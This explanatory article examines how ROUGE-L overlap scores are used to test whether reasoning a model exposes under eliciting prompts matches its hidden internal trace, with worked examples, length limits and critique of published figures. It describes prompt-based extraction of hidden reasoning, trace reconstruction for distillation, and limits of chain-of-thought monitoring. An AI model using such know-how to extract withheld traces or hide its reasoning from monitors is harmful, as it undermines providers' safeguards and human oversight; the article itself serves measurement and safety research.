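# Measuring whether a visible reasoning trace matches a model's internal reasoning with text-overlap metrics

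## What is compared when a visible trace is checked against internal reasoning?

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it gives its answer. Other language models will also do this if a user asks them to work step by step. Researchers call the written steps a reasoning trace, or a chain of thought. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that training usually rewards the model for a good final answer and doesn't grade the steps, so the steps take whatever form helps the model get the answer right.

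A reasoning model normally writes its trace in a separate channel from its reply. The text in that channel, the internal trace, can be much longer than the reply. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words). In one sample response in the guide, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning, so the user can read only 162 tokens but is billed for all 1,186.

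Elicitation is any prompt or setting meant to make a model show its reasoning in its visible output. The reasoning text that appears there is the exposed trace. It may be a copy of the internal trace, a loose retelling of it, or a tidy explanation the model composed for the reply. To find out which, researchers usually compare the two traces with ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that both contain in the same order, even with other words in between. This comparison requires the internal trace, which the largest American providers withhold.

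### What providers show

Anthropic never returns the internal trace of its current Claude models. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's developer documentation as of 25 November 2026, developers can instead get a summary of the reasoning written by a different model. On newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, even the summary is off by default. Several of these models may also refuse requests to include their internal reasoning in the reply. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, but Anthropic switched to summaries with the Claude 4 models, according to the Amazon Web Services page *Differences in thinking across model versions*.

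OpenAI does not expose the raw text either, and according to its guide, developers receive a summary only if they ask for one. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* listed final responses, reasoning summaries and tool interactions as the content that users normally see. Google likewise offers optional "thought summaries" for its Gemini models in place of the raw thoughts. All three companies can also give developers an encrypted version of the reasoning, which developers cannot read but can send back with a later request so that the model can continue from it.

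The software engineer Sean Goedecke notes that the programming interfaces of DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese model families, return the chain of thought verbatim. OpenAI's hosted models do not offer the raw chain of thought, but its gpt-oss models, which are open-weight and so can be downloaded and run by anyone, do provide it, according to the company's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*.

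The main stated reason for withholding the exact trace is to prevent distillation, the practice of training one model (the student) on the output of another (the teacher). OpenAI argues that traces are especially valuable as training data because they can contain information that the final answer leaves out, and that a student can pick up the teacher's skills in areas such as hacking without its safeguards. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, also describes reasoning traces as a prime target for copying. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports an internal OpenAI study in which students trained on exact traces generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks than students trained on summaries.

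Anthropic gives a shorter explanation. It says that summaries prevent misuse, and that omitting them as well makes the reply start sooner. Google's documentation gives no reason. Korbak and colleagues, who include staff of all three companies, raise a different concern. If users could read the traces, developers would be under pressure to train the traces to look safe, which would make them less useful for detecting misbehaviour. They don't recommend for or against showing traces to users.

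### Three traces from one question

*Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (Lu, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a user's prompt can bring hidden reasoning into the visible output. The researchers used open-weight models, so they could record the internal trace and check the visible output against it. Their design uses three texts, r0, r1 and r2.

Suppose the question is "What is 18 × 5?" The researcher first asks the model without the eliciting prompt and records its internal trace, r0. The researcher then asks again with the eliciting prompt added. The model writes a new internal trace, r1, then some visible working, r2, and then its answer. So r1 and r2 come from the same run, while r0 comes from a separate one.

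Here are two ways this could turn out, both invented for illustration:

| Case | r0 (internal, ordinary prompt) | r1 (internal, eliciting prompt) | r2 (exposed, eliciting prompt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor copy | 18 times 10 is 180, and half of that is 90. | 18 times 10 is 180, and half of that is 90. | 20 times 5 is 100, take away 10, so 90. |
| Changed reasoning | 18 times 10 is 180, and half of that is 90. | 20 times 5 is 100, take away 10, so 90. | 20 times 5 is 100, take away 10, so 90. |

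In the "poor copy" case, the eliciting prompt did not change the model's internal text, but the visible working misreports it. In the "changed reasoning" case, the visible working copies the internal text exactly, but the prompt made the model use a different method. Only r1 differs between the two rows, so a researcher who had only r0 and r2 would compute the same low score for both and could not tell which case it was. Checking the answer would not help, since it is 90 throughout.

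The three texts give three ROUGE-L scores: R12 between r1 and r2, R01 between r0 and r1, and R02 between r0 and r2. The poor copy has a perfect R01 and a low R12, while the changed reasoning has a low R01 and a perfect R12. Real traces run to hundreds or thousands of words and do not fit these two patterns as clearly, partly because a model that answers the same question twice will usually word its reasoning differently even when the prompt is unchanged.

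For the same reason, R12 is not enough alone. A researcher who compared only r1 and r2 in the "changed reasoning" case would find a perfect match and might conclude that the user had seen how the model normally multiplies 18 by 5, when the user had actually seen how it does so after an eliciting prompt.

### The four properties

Lu and colleagues score an elicitation on four properties, and the overlap scores supply only part of the evidence.

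Structural validity is the percentage of responses that a program can split into a reasoning part followed by an answer. It determines which responses the other metrics describe. Across the six models that Lu and colleagues compared under their standard elicitation, it ranged from 61.0% to 89.8%. When they tested defences, they computed overlap only on the responses that parsed. One defence, which retrained the model to resist the elicitation prompts, lowered Qwen3-14B's structural validity from 78.2% to 50.0%, so the overlap scores for that defence cover only half of the model's responses. An average R12 reported without structural validity could come from a small share of responses in which the model complied unusually well with the prompt.

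Exposure fidelity, measured by R12, is how closely the exposed trace matches the internal trace of the same run. Of the four properties, it is the one that indicates whether the user saw the hidden text.

Behaviour preservation means that elicitation leaves the model's answers and reasoning as they would have been without it. Lu and colleagues check it with R01 and the rate at which final answers match. They also use R02 to check whether the visible text stays close to the ordinary line of reasoning. A low R02 can't be interpreted without the other two scores, for the reason given in the 18 × 5 example.

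Functional utility is whether the exposed traces are any good as training material. Lu and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on traces from larger Qwen models and then tested it on mathematics and coding problems. This is the property that matters most to a company worried about distillation, and it is tempting to read it as a sign of authenticity too: if the traces teach a student to reason, surely they are the teacher's real reasoning. The results do not bear that out. On problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the student scored 2.2% before this training. It reached 13.3% after training on Qwen3-14B's internal traces and the same 13.3% after training on its exposed traces. But it reached 20.0% after training on traces that a separate model had reconstructed, without access to the internal trace, from what an outsider can see. Those reconstructions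 were the best of the three on this test, and none of them was a copy of anything. (They did badly on coding problems, where the student scored 2.6% against 18.3% with exposed traces, so they were hardly a general substitute.)

Lu and colleagues draw the same distinction in their experimental setup. A trace may help a student because it reflects the teacher's reasoning, or because it is a plausible rationale that the teacher produced under the influence of the prompt. Functional utility cannot distinguish between these two explanations, so they also measure exposure fidelity and behaviour preservation.

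### Two gaps under one phrase

So far, "internal reasoning" has meant text in a hidden channel. Many readers will instead take it to mean the computation inside the model that produces the answer. That computation operates on large arrays of numbers, called activations, and the internal trace is one of its products. Lu and colleagues call the internal trace an "operational object", meaning something they can record and compare, and say they do not claim it is the one true record of the model's thinking.

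There are therefore two gaps between what a user reads and how the model reached its answer, one between the exposed text and the internal text, and another between the internal text and the computation. People often conclude that they know how the model reached its answer because the visible reasoning matches the hidden reasoning, but that match only addresses the first gap.

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sorts what an observer might have access to into four tiers, ordered by how close each is to the model's computation. The last column of the table below shows where the material used in an overlap study falls on this scale.

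| Access tier | What the observer has | Where the texts belong |
|---|---|---|
| I. Internal computation | Activations, attention patterns, causal pathways | None of the three traces |
| II. Raw reasoning trace | The reasoning tokens as the model generated them | r0 and r1 |
| III. Processed reasoning trace | A summarised, filtered or compressed version | The summaries that providers return |
| IV. User-facing explanation | The explanation in an interface or report | r2, most nearly |

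Placing r2 in Tier IV is a judgement call, because Li and colleagues have no tier for reasoning that a prompt elicits in the reply. Tier IV fits best because the model writes r2 as part of its visible output, which remains true even if r2 matches the Tier II text word for word.

Every step away from the computation can lose or add information. A summary may drop the hedging, backtracking and self-corrections, which a reader would need to judge how confident the model was, and it may add coherence the original lacked. A user-facing explanation may favour clarity, company policy or persuasion over accuracy. Li and colleagues state these risks but do not measure them. Their experiments stay within Tiers I and II, and they leave the gap between Tier II and Tier IV for future work. R12 measures across that gap. The two papers study different gaps, so a good result in one does not carry over to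 the other.

Li and colleagues call a reasoning step faithful when the model's activations encode the step's content and that encoding contributes causally to the output. ROUGE-L can't show whether the internal text meets either condition, because it compares only two strings of words and uses no activations. In the 18 × 5 example, R12 is perfect if r1 and r2 are identical. The model could get that score by multiplying 18 by 10 and halving the result, or by producing 90 in a single step, as a person recalls a times table, and writing out the working for form's sake.

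The size of this gap probably depends on the task. Korbak and colleagues point out that in a Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, information passes upward through a fixed number of layers. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it again. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the trace, which serves as the model's working memory. For hard problems, some of the model's reasoning must therefore appear in the text, though some may not, and a human reader may not understand what does appear. For a problem as easy as 18 × 5, the model may not need the text at all.

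The argument also depends on the model's architecture. Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that new designs might do more of their reasoning in activations without putting it into words. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique behind the performance of OpenAI's Astra also means the model will reveal less of its "thinking". An overlap score would not reflect such a change. If a model's internal trace held half as much of its reasoning, the model could still copy that trace perfectly into its reply, and R12 would be just as high.

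Overlap scores measure only the gap between the exposed text and the internal text, and only when researchers can record the internal trace. Researchers can do this with an open-weight model because they run it themselves. With a closed model, an outsider has only r2 and perhaps a summary. Scoring r2 against the summary is a poor substitute. At Anthropic, a different model writes the summary, so a low score could reflect the summariser's wording as easily as a bad copy by the model under study. Lu and colleagues did not try to elicit hidden reasoning from commercial models, citing the providers' restrictions on reverse engineering and on training competing models from their output.

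Providers can run such checks on their own systems because they have the traces. OpenAI tested whether automated attackers could recover reasoning that a model had generated for an earlier prompt, and reported that the average success rate fell from 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards to 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures measure how often extraction succeeded, so they can't be compared directly with R12. The published evidence on overlap that follows comes from open-weight models, and Lu and colleagues caution that closed systems may suppress or isolate their traces in other ways.

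## How does ROUGE-L turn two traces into one number?

ROUGE-L, the overlap score behind R12, R01 and R02, comes from Lin's *ROUGE* (2004), a paper about grading machine-written summaries by comparing them with human-written ones. ROUGE stands for "Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation". Grading summaries by hand would have taken more than 3,000 hours, even for a simple evaluation on the scale of the Document Understanding Conference, a large summarisation contest.

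A study of reasoning traces uses the internal trace in place of the human summary and the exposed trace in place of the machine summary. The calculation is the same, but the traces are much longer than the summaries of 10 to 400 words that Lin had in mind.

### The longest common subsequence

A subsequence of a text is what remains after deleting any number of its words and keeping the rest in order. The longest common subsequence (LCS) of two texts is the longest one that both contain. In Lin's example, the LCS of "police killed the gunman" and "police kill the gunman" is "police the gunman", which is three words long. The words don't have to be adjacent in the original texts, so the mismatch between "killed" and "kill" doesn't break the sequence.

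Checking every subsequence would take far too long. A nine-word sentence has 511, and each added word roughly doubles that number. Programs instead use dynamic programming, which fills in a table. Each cell holds the length of the LCS for the words up to that row and column. Google Cloud's *Evaluate Summarization* gives the rule for filling a cell. If the row's word and the column's word match, the cell gets the number diagonally up and to the left, plus one. If they differ, it gets the larger of the number above and the number to the left. Anything off the edge of the table counts as zero.

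Lu and colleagues print sample traces for a question about a box with 5 black, 7 gold and 8 pink ties, which asks for the probability of drawing a pink one. Suppose a model's internal trace were "eight of twenty ties are pink so two fifths" and the exposed trace were "pink ties are eight of twenty so two fifths". (Both sentences are invented.) Here is the table for the first six words of each, with the internal trace down the side:

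| | pink | ties | are | eight | of | twenty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **eight** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **of** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **twenty** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **ties** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **are** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| **pink** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The bottom right cell holds the answer, 3, which is the length of "eight of twenty". The phrase "ties are" also appears in both texts, but it comes after "eight of twenty" in one and before it in the other, so a single sequence can't include both. Each sentence then ends with "so two fifths", which adds three words and brings the LCS to 6.

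### From a count to a score

Let m be the number of words in the exposed trace and n the number in the internal trace. (Lin uses the letters the other way round.) Then:

- precision = LCS / m, the share of the exposed trace that matches
- recall = LCS / n, the share of the internal trace that matches
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × LCS / (m + n)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It ranges from 0, when the texts have no word in common, to 1, when they are identical. It is the same whichever text is the reference. For the two sentences about ties, m and n are both 9, so F1 is 12/18, or 0.667.

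Now suppose the exposed trace had been "eight of twenty ties are not pink so three fifths". This contradicts the internal trace and ends with a different probability. But eight of its ten words match the internal trace in order, so its precision is 0.800 and its recall is 0.889. Its ROUGE-L F1 is 16/19, or 0.842, which is well above the score for the faithful rewording.

Moving a phrase lowers the ROUGE-L score for every word in the phrase, while adding a "not" barely lowers it. The effect of the "not" shrinks as the text gets longer. A 1,000-word copy with one "not" added would score 0.9995.

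### Other ways to count overlap

ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, regardless of order, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. N-gram Jaccard divides the number of distinct n-grams (runs of n words) that occur in both texts by the number that occur in either. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures the share of one text's n-grams that also occur in the other. It usually combines the shares for runs of one to four words and applies a penalty if the first text is too short. Token F1 uses the same formula as ROUGE-1 but may split the text into different units.

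| Score | Rewording, same meaning | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L (F1) | 0.667 | 0.842 |
| ROUGE-1 (F1) | 1.000 | 0.842 |
| ROUGE-2 (F1) | 0.625 | 0.588 |
| Jaccard on word pairs | 0.455 | 0.417 |
| BLEU, unsmoothed | 0 | 0.467 |

Three of the five metrics score the rewording higher, but that doesn't show that ROUGE-L is simply the wrong choice. ROUGE-1 ranks this pair correctly only because the rewording happens to use exactly the same nine words. The nonsense sentence "two of twenty ties are pink so eight fifths" uses them too, so it would also get a perfect ROUGE-1, although its ROUGE-L is lower, at 0.778. BLEU gives the rewording zero because no run of four words survives the reordering.

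On real traces, the scores can differ widely. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, trained a model to reconstruct DeepSeek-R1's traces from what a user can see, then compared the reconstructions with the real traces. On a scale of 0 to 100, one set of reconstructions scored 16.64 on BLEU, 24.84 on ROUGE-L, 29.72 on ROUGE-2, 52.76 on token F1 and 56.59 on ROUGE-1. Someone reporting only one metric could therefore claim that a quarter of the reasoning matched, using ROUGE-L, or more than half, using ROUGE-1.

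ROUGE-L is lower than ROUGE-2 there, which is a little surprising because sharing a pair of adjacent words sounds harder than sharing words with gaps between them. This is probably because of the texts' length. In texts of several thousand words, most of the common word pairs will appear somewhere in both, while the words in an LCS must appear in the same order in both texts from beginning to end. Lu and colleagues' traces show the same pattern. For Qwen3-14B, the ordinary internal trace and the exposed trace score 0.573 on ROUGE-1, 0.364 on ROUGE-2 and 0.322 on ROUGE-L.

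ROUGE-L also gives no extra credit for consecutive matches, which is a drawback in a test for copying. In Lin's example, the reference is A B C D E F G, and the texts A B C D H I K and A H B K C I D both have an LCS of four and a ROUGE-L of 0.571. The four matching letters are consecutive in the first text but scattered among other letters in the second. Lin's variant, ROUGE-W, gives more weight to consecutive matches and scores the two texts 0.571 and 0.286. Trace studies could use it to distinguish copied passages from scattered common words.

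### The length limit

An exposed trace is often much shorter than the internal one, and this alone limits F1. Suppose the internal trace has length n and the exposed trace has length m = pn, where p is less than 1. The LCS can't be longer than the shorter text, so it is at most pn. F1 is therefore at most 2pn / (pn + n), which simplifies to 2p / (1 + p).

| Exposed trace as a fraction of the internal trace | Highest possible F1 |
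|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.182 |
| 0.2 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 |
| 0.8 | 0.889 |
| 1.0 | 1.000 |

A visible trace one fifth as long as the internal trace can have an F1 of at most 0.333, even if every word in it is copied in order, because its precision would be 1 and its recall 0.2. Precision and recall together describe this extract well, but the same F1 could also come from a full-length trace that matched the internal trace badly.

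In one set of tests, Lu and colleagues report R02 and the ratio of the exposed trace's length to that of r0, the internal trace under an ordinary prompt. The limits below follow from these ratios.

| Model | Length ratio | Limit on F1 | R02 | R02 as a share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.564 | 0.721 | 0.279 | 39% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 0.155 | 0.268 | 0.240 | 89% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0.231 | 0.375 | 0.200 | 53% |
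| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.729 | 0.843 | 0.321 | 38% |

By R02 alone, DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranks first and Qwen3-235B-A22B third, but as a share of the highest possible score, Qwen3-235B-A22B is far ahead and DeepSeek-V4-Pro is last. The last column isn't reliable on its own either, because a short text is more likely to find matches in a long one by chance. Still, 0.240 is clearly a stronger result than it looks against a maximum of 1.

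The same limit means that an F1 of F requires the shorter text to be at least F / (2 − F) times as long as the longer one. Qwen3-235B-A22B has an R12 of 0.394 in the same tests, so its exposed trace must be at least 0.245 times as long as r1, the internal trace from the same run. But the exposed trace is only 0.155 times as long as r0. Taken at face value, these figures mean that r1 was at most 63% as long as r0, so the eliciting prompt shortened the model's internal reasoning by more than a third.

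This is approximate because the limit holds exactly for one pair of texts, and the published figures are averages. If 0.155 is the average of each question's length ratio, the average F1 can't exceed 0.268, because the limit rises more slowly as the ratio grows. If 0.155 is the average exposed length divided by the average internal length, a few unusual pairs could push the average F1 above that limit. The units may also differ, since researchers often count length in the model's own tokens, while ROUGE programs count words.

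A limit estimated from average lengths can be far off. Zhang and colleagues prompted a model to reconstruct R1's traces without training it for the task. The reconstructions averaged 978.5 tokens and the real traces 6,130.6, which gives a limit of 27.5 on their 0 to 100 scale. ROUGE-1 was 26.77, just below the limit, which means that nearly every word of the short texts occurred somewhere in the long ones. But token F1, which should have the same limit, was 35.36. Either token F1 counted repeated words differently, or the lengths varied a good deal between questions.

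### Choices that move the score

"ROUGE-L" on its own does not identify one calculation. Google's *ROUGE score*, the documentation of a widely copied Python program, warns that some other Python versions give results that differ from those of Lin's original software. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) adds a useful check: scores of exactly 0 or 1 across a large dataset often mean that the program has a bug. (For a single pair of traces a 1 may be real, if the model copied its text exactly.)

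Lin's full formula has a weight, β, for the importance of recall relative to precision. F1 is the case where β is 1. The Document Understanding Conference set β so high that only recall counted, which suited a contest with fixed-length summaries. When length is not fixed, recall favours longer exposed traces, because extra text can add matches but never remove them, and precision favours shorter ones.

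Lu and colleagues define their three scores only as ROUGE-L, without specifying recall, precision or F1, but the scores are probably F1. They can't be recall against r0, because that can't exceed the length ratio, and Qwen3-235B-A22B has an R02 of 0.240 with a ratio of 0.155. Precision is possible but hard to believe, because it would mean that only 24% of the exposed words could be matched in order in a text more than six times as long. Common words alone should match more than that.

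A program has to tokenise the text, or split it into words, before comparing them. According to Lightning AI's *ROUGE Score*, the documentation for another common version of ROUGE, the default is to replace every character that isn't a letter or digit with a space. This is harmless for news summaries, but in mathematics it deletes minus signs, operators and decimal points. "x = −3" and "x = 3" both become "x 3" and match perfectly, and "2/5", "2 + 5" and "2.5" all become "2 5".

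The same default can also hide a match. In LaTeX, the markup language for formulas, a fraction includes the command "frac", which remains as an extra word that the plain "2/5" doesn't have. Zhang and colleagues found LaTeX in 71.9% of the reasoning summaries they collected from GPT-5.4 mini. Numerals also don't match number words. If the exposed trace about ties were "8 of 20 ties are pink so 2/5", it would have the same meaning and order as the internal trace, but only five of its nine words would match and its F1 would be 0.556. That is lower than the reordered sentence's score and much lower than the contradiction's.

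A researcher comparing mathematical traces should therefore put numbers and formulas into one form first, and use a tokeniser that keeps the signs.

**Stemming.** A stemmer cuts off word endings so that related forms match. It turns "killed" into "kill", so Lin's two sentences about the gunman score 1 instead of 0.75. Stemming is optional in Google's program and in the Hugging Face version, which wraps Google's code. Lightning AI's version leaves it off by default. Stemming probably matters little for an exact copy and more for a loose retelling.

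Lin's original software could also drop about 600 common words (stopwords) before comparing. Google left this feature out, partly because the list had no clear licence and partly because it included words that some tasks need, such as numbers and the names of days and months. Dropping numbers from a trace about arithmetic would be a bad idea, but dropping "so" and "the" might help, since long texts share many such words whatever their topic.

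**Truncation.** Researchers sometimes cut long traces off at a fixed length before scoring. Lu and colleagues give results for what appears to be the same set of Qwen3-14B responses in two places, with identical structural validity (78.2%) and identical answer match (33.8%). The overlap scores differ:

| Score | First table | Table marked "full untruncated traces" |
|---|---|---|
| R12 | 0.482 | 0.618 |
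| R01 | 0.263 | 0.337 |
| R02 | 0.288 | 0.322 |

The most likely explanation is that the first table used shortened traces. If so, shortening them lowered R12 by 0.136 even though what the model wrote was the same. It also changed which pair of traces scored as closer, since R02 is higher than R01 in the first table and lower in the second.

If the exposed trace is a condensed version of the internal one, its first 500 words may cover the whole argument, while the first 500 words of the internal trace cover only the beginning. If both are cut at 500 words, ROUGE-L then compares different parts of the reasoning.

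Lin defined two versions of ROUGE-L. The sentence-level version treats each text as a single sequence, as in the examples so far. The summary-level version splits both texts into sentences, compares each reference sentence with every sentence of the other text, and pools the matching words. In Lin's example, the reference sentence is w1 w2 w3 w4 w5. One candidate sentence matches w1 and w2, another matches w1, w3 and w5, and together they match four of the five words.

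In Google's program, the sentence-level version is "rougeL" and the summary-level version is "rougeLsum", and line breaks mark the ends of sentences. The choice of version can matter a lot for traces with many line breaks. If one trace has "eight of twenty ties are pink" on one line and "so two fifths" on the next, and the other has the same lines in reverse order, rougeL falls to 0.667 because the LCS can include only one of the lines, while the pooled rougeLsum score stays at 1.

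Checking whether the exposed trace preserves the order of the steps requires the single-sequence version. Pooling works better for finding copied sentences wherever they appear, although it would miss a model that gave its conclusion first and then found reasons for it.

Because of these choices, R12 values from different papers can't safely be compared unless each paper states the program, the settings, any truncation and the trace lengths. Reporting precision and recall too would take little space and remove much of the guesswork.

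### Agreement with human judgement

Lin tested ROUGE by checking whether it ranked the same systems highly as human judges did. ROUGE-L's correlation with the human scores was 0.99 for 100-word summaries of single documents in the 2002 contest, and 0.97 for ten-word summaries in 2003. For 100-word summaries of several documents, with a single human summary as the reference, it was only 0.49 to 0.62, depending on the year.

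These figures compare systems by their average scores over dozens or hundreds of summaries. *References Matter* (2025) tested summarisation metrics on two datasets and found little or no correlation with human judgement for individual summaries. On one of the datasets, SummEval, the correlation was generally higher when the researchers compared systems. The correlation was also lower for summaries by large language models than for those by older systems, which fits earlier evidence that overlap scores become less informative as the writing improves. As with systems, an average R12 over 500 questions is better evidence than the R12 of one trace, although averaging doesn't remove a bias such as the length limit.

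Other recent work is mostly unfavourable. *LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 automatic metrics and AI graders with human ratings of more than 1,500 summaries, some of documents as long as 27,000 words. ROUGE and BLEU correlated weakly or even negatively with the ratings. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review, found that studies comparing metrics with human judgement often report no correlation or inconsistent results, and that their tasks, data and statistics differ so much that the studies are hard to compare.

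The worst figure comes from *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), which tested ROUGE-L on factual questions. It examined the common practice of counting an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L F1 against a reference answer is at least 0.3. Three people judged each of 200 answers. ROUGE-L's agreement score with their verdicts was 0.142, compared with 0.723 for a language model acting as judge. The researchers had chosen the 200 answers to include many on which ROUGE-L and the language model disagreed, so ROUGE-L would probably do better on an ordinary sample.

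The length limit is again part of the problem in that test. If the reference answer is one word long, any reply of six words or more has an F1 of at most 0.286 and fails the 0.3 threshold, even if it contains the right word. A threshold chosen for one kind of text can be meaningless for another, so 0.3 shouldn't be used for traces.

ROUGE did correlate with human grades in *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law. People graded 45 solutions without knowing who had written them, and ROUGE's correlation with their grades was 0.68. It was nearly the same for the 30 solutions by people (0.67) as for the 15 by language models (0.68). Legal answers of this kind follow a set form and use fixed terms, so good solutions may differ less in wording from the reference. The sample is also small.

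Mathematical traces share some of that fixed vocabulary, but the bigger difference is that the people in these studies judged whether a text was good or correct, while R12 is supposed to show whether one text repeats another. Counting shared words suits that purpose much better. A full verbatim copy will score close to 1 under almost any settings, and two texts with hardly a word in common will score close to 0.

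Intermediate scores, which include most of the published values, are ambiguous. An R12 of 0.5 could come from a word-for-word extract one third as long as the internal trace, or from a full-length retelling that shares half of its words. Lu and colleagues call ROUGE-L useful for comparing the surface of two texts but insufficient for deciding whether the reasoning is equivalent. In further tests, they add measures based on embeddings and entailment, which try to compare meaning.

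## What overlap has been measured between internal and exposed traces?

Most of the published R12 values come from Lu and colleagues, who released their paper in June 2026 and later revised it. Their main target was Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. They ran it on 500 questions from OpenThoughts-114k, a public dataset of reasoning problems, and recorded both the internal trace and the visible text. They used 24 versions of a prompt containing examples to elicit the reasoning.

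The comparison used two control prompts without examples. One told the model to repeat its reasoning in the visible reply, and the other told it to write out its full step-by-step reasoning there. In every run, including the controls, the model also had a standing instruction to keep its reasoning in the hidden channel and show only the final answer. This instruction was the only protection for the trace. Both controls conflicted with it, which may have lowered their scores.

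When Lu and colleagues simply asked Qwen3-14B to repeat its reasoning, R12 was 0.132. Under the best of the 24 prompts, it was 0.482. Choosing the best prompt on the same 500 questions inflates its score slightly, but the result doesn't depend on that one prompt. The next two scored 0.477 and 0.472, and 20 of the 24 scored more than twice as high as the control.

In the sample traces, which illustrate the higher scores, the exposed trace copies the internal one with light editing and some cuts. For the question about the ties, the exposed trace opens with the same sentences, word for word, as the internal trace from that run. Near the end, the internal trace counts the ties a second time and converts the fraction to a decimal as a check, while the exposed trace goes straight to the answer. In the training data that Lu and colleagues released, another exposed trace replaces a list of the answer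 options with a remark that they concern "the signs and magnitudes" of the roots.

The control scored low even though 96.0% of its responses had the requested structure. The model probably did not copy its internal trace into the visible reply because models usually write a condensed solution there. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) sorted the steps in internal traces and in ordinary visible solutions by type of thinking, using a scheme from education research. Evaluation, such as checking a result, made up 18.8% of the internal steps but only 5.4% of the visible ones. Recalling facts and applying methods made up nearly three quarters of the visible steps. The models in that study were not asked to repeat anything, but a model that wrote the same kind of solution when asked to repeat its reasoning would get a low R12 even if the solution were correct.

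### How much of the gain is length?

The best prompt also produced much longer exposed traces, averaging 1,115 tokens compared with 320 for the control, in the table that Lu and colleagues mark as using full, untruncated traces. R12 in that table rises from 0.141 for the control to 0.618 for the best prompt. Because length limits F1, some of this gain would have appeared even if the model had copied no more accurately.

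The third column below gives a rough estimate of what the control would have scored if it had been 1,115 tokens long and had matched the internal trace at the same rate per token. The length of the internal traces is unknown, so the estimate assumes that they were equally long under both prompts and at least as long as the exposed ones, which means they averaged at least 1,115 tokens. They can't have averaged much more than 2,490, because an exposed trace of 1,115 tokens could not then have reached an R12 of 0.618.

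| Assumed length of internal trace | Highest possible R12 at 320 tokens | Control's R12 if extended to 1,115 tokens | Share of the gain due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,115 tokens | 0.446 | 0.316 | 37% |
| 2,490 tokens | 0.228 | 0.383 | 51% |

Under these assumptions, between a third and a half of the gain comes from length, and the rest comes from closer copying. These shares are rough, because the estimate treats averages as if they described a single pair of traces, and the eliciting prompt may have changed the length of the internal trace.

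Other results for Qwen3-14B also suggest that trace length alone doesn't explain the differences in R12. Lu and colleagues varied where the examples in the prompt came from. Two versions produced exposed traces of nearly equal length, 927 and 919 tokens, but R12 was 0.460 for the first and 0.550 for the second. Another version produced traces of only 617 tokens, yet its R12 was 0.454, close to that of the first.

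A better control would have produced visible text about as long as the eliciting prompt did, because length alone can change overlap scores, as research on summarization has shown. *Discrete Optimization for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization with Word-Level Extraction* (2020) scored summaries made of a text's opening words. Taking about 18 words instead of the usual 8 raised ROUGE-1 F1 by 4.2 points out of 100. The paper recommends reporting average length and comparing only systems with outputs of similar length. Longer summaries don't always score higher, though. In *An Empirical Comparison of Text Summarization* (2025), ROUGE-1 F1 for summaries by language models was highest at 100 tokens and lower at both 50 and 150.

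### Five scores for one model

Lu and colleagues report five different R12 values for Qwen3-14B under their example-based elicitation:

| R12 | Where it appears | Responses that parsed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.482 | Comparison of the 24 prompts | 78.2% |
| 0.502 | Repeat of the best prompt in a further test | 81.4% |
| 0.618 | Table of untruncated traces | 78.2% |
| 0.730 | Comparison of ROUGE-L with scores based on meaning | – |
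| 0.197 | Comparison of traces from the same run and from different runs | – |

Parse rates seem to explain the gap between 0.482 and 0.618 better than truncation does. Under the best prompt, 21.8% of responses did not parse, and a researcher can either leave those out of the average or count them as zero. Dividing 0.482 by 0.782, the share that parsed, gives 0.616, and dividing 0.502 by 0.814 gives 0.617. Both are within 0.002 of the 0.618 in the untruncated table.

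The first three values probably all reflect the same average of about 0.617 per parsed response, with parsing failures counted as zero in the first two tables and left out of the third. Dividing by the parse rate to correct for those failures also raises the control's 0.132 to 0.138, close to the 0.141 in the untruncated table. The same correction narrows R01's range across the 24 prompts from 0.177–0.278 to 0.314–0.352. If this explanation is right, truncation made very little difference to R12.

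Lu and colleagues do not give this explanation, which is an inference from the published numbers. One number, R02, doesn't fit it. R02 is 0.322 in the untruncated table, so counting failures as zero should give 0.252, but the other table has 0.288. Perhaps the failed responses still contained some visible text that the program could compare with r0.

The 0.730 is harder to explain. Counting the failures differently can't produce it, because it is higher than the average for parsed responses. Lu and colleagues write that the test's other settings follow the main paper, which suggests a value of about 0.48 or 0.62. They may have scored a smaller or cleaner set of responses, but they don't explain the difference.

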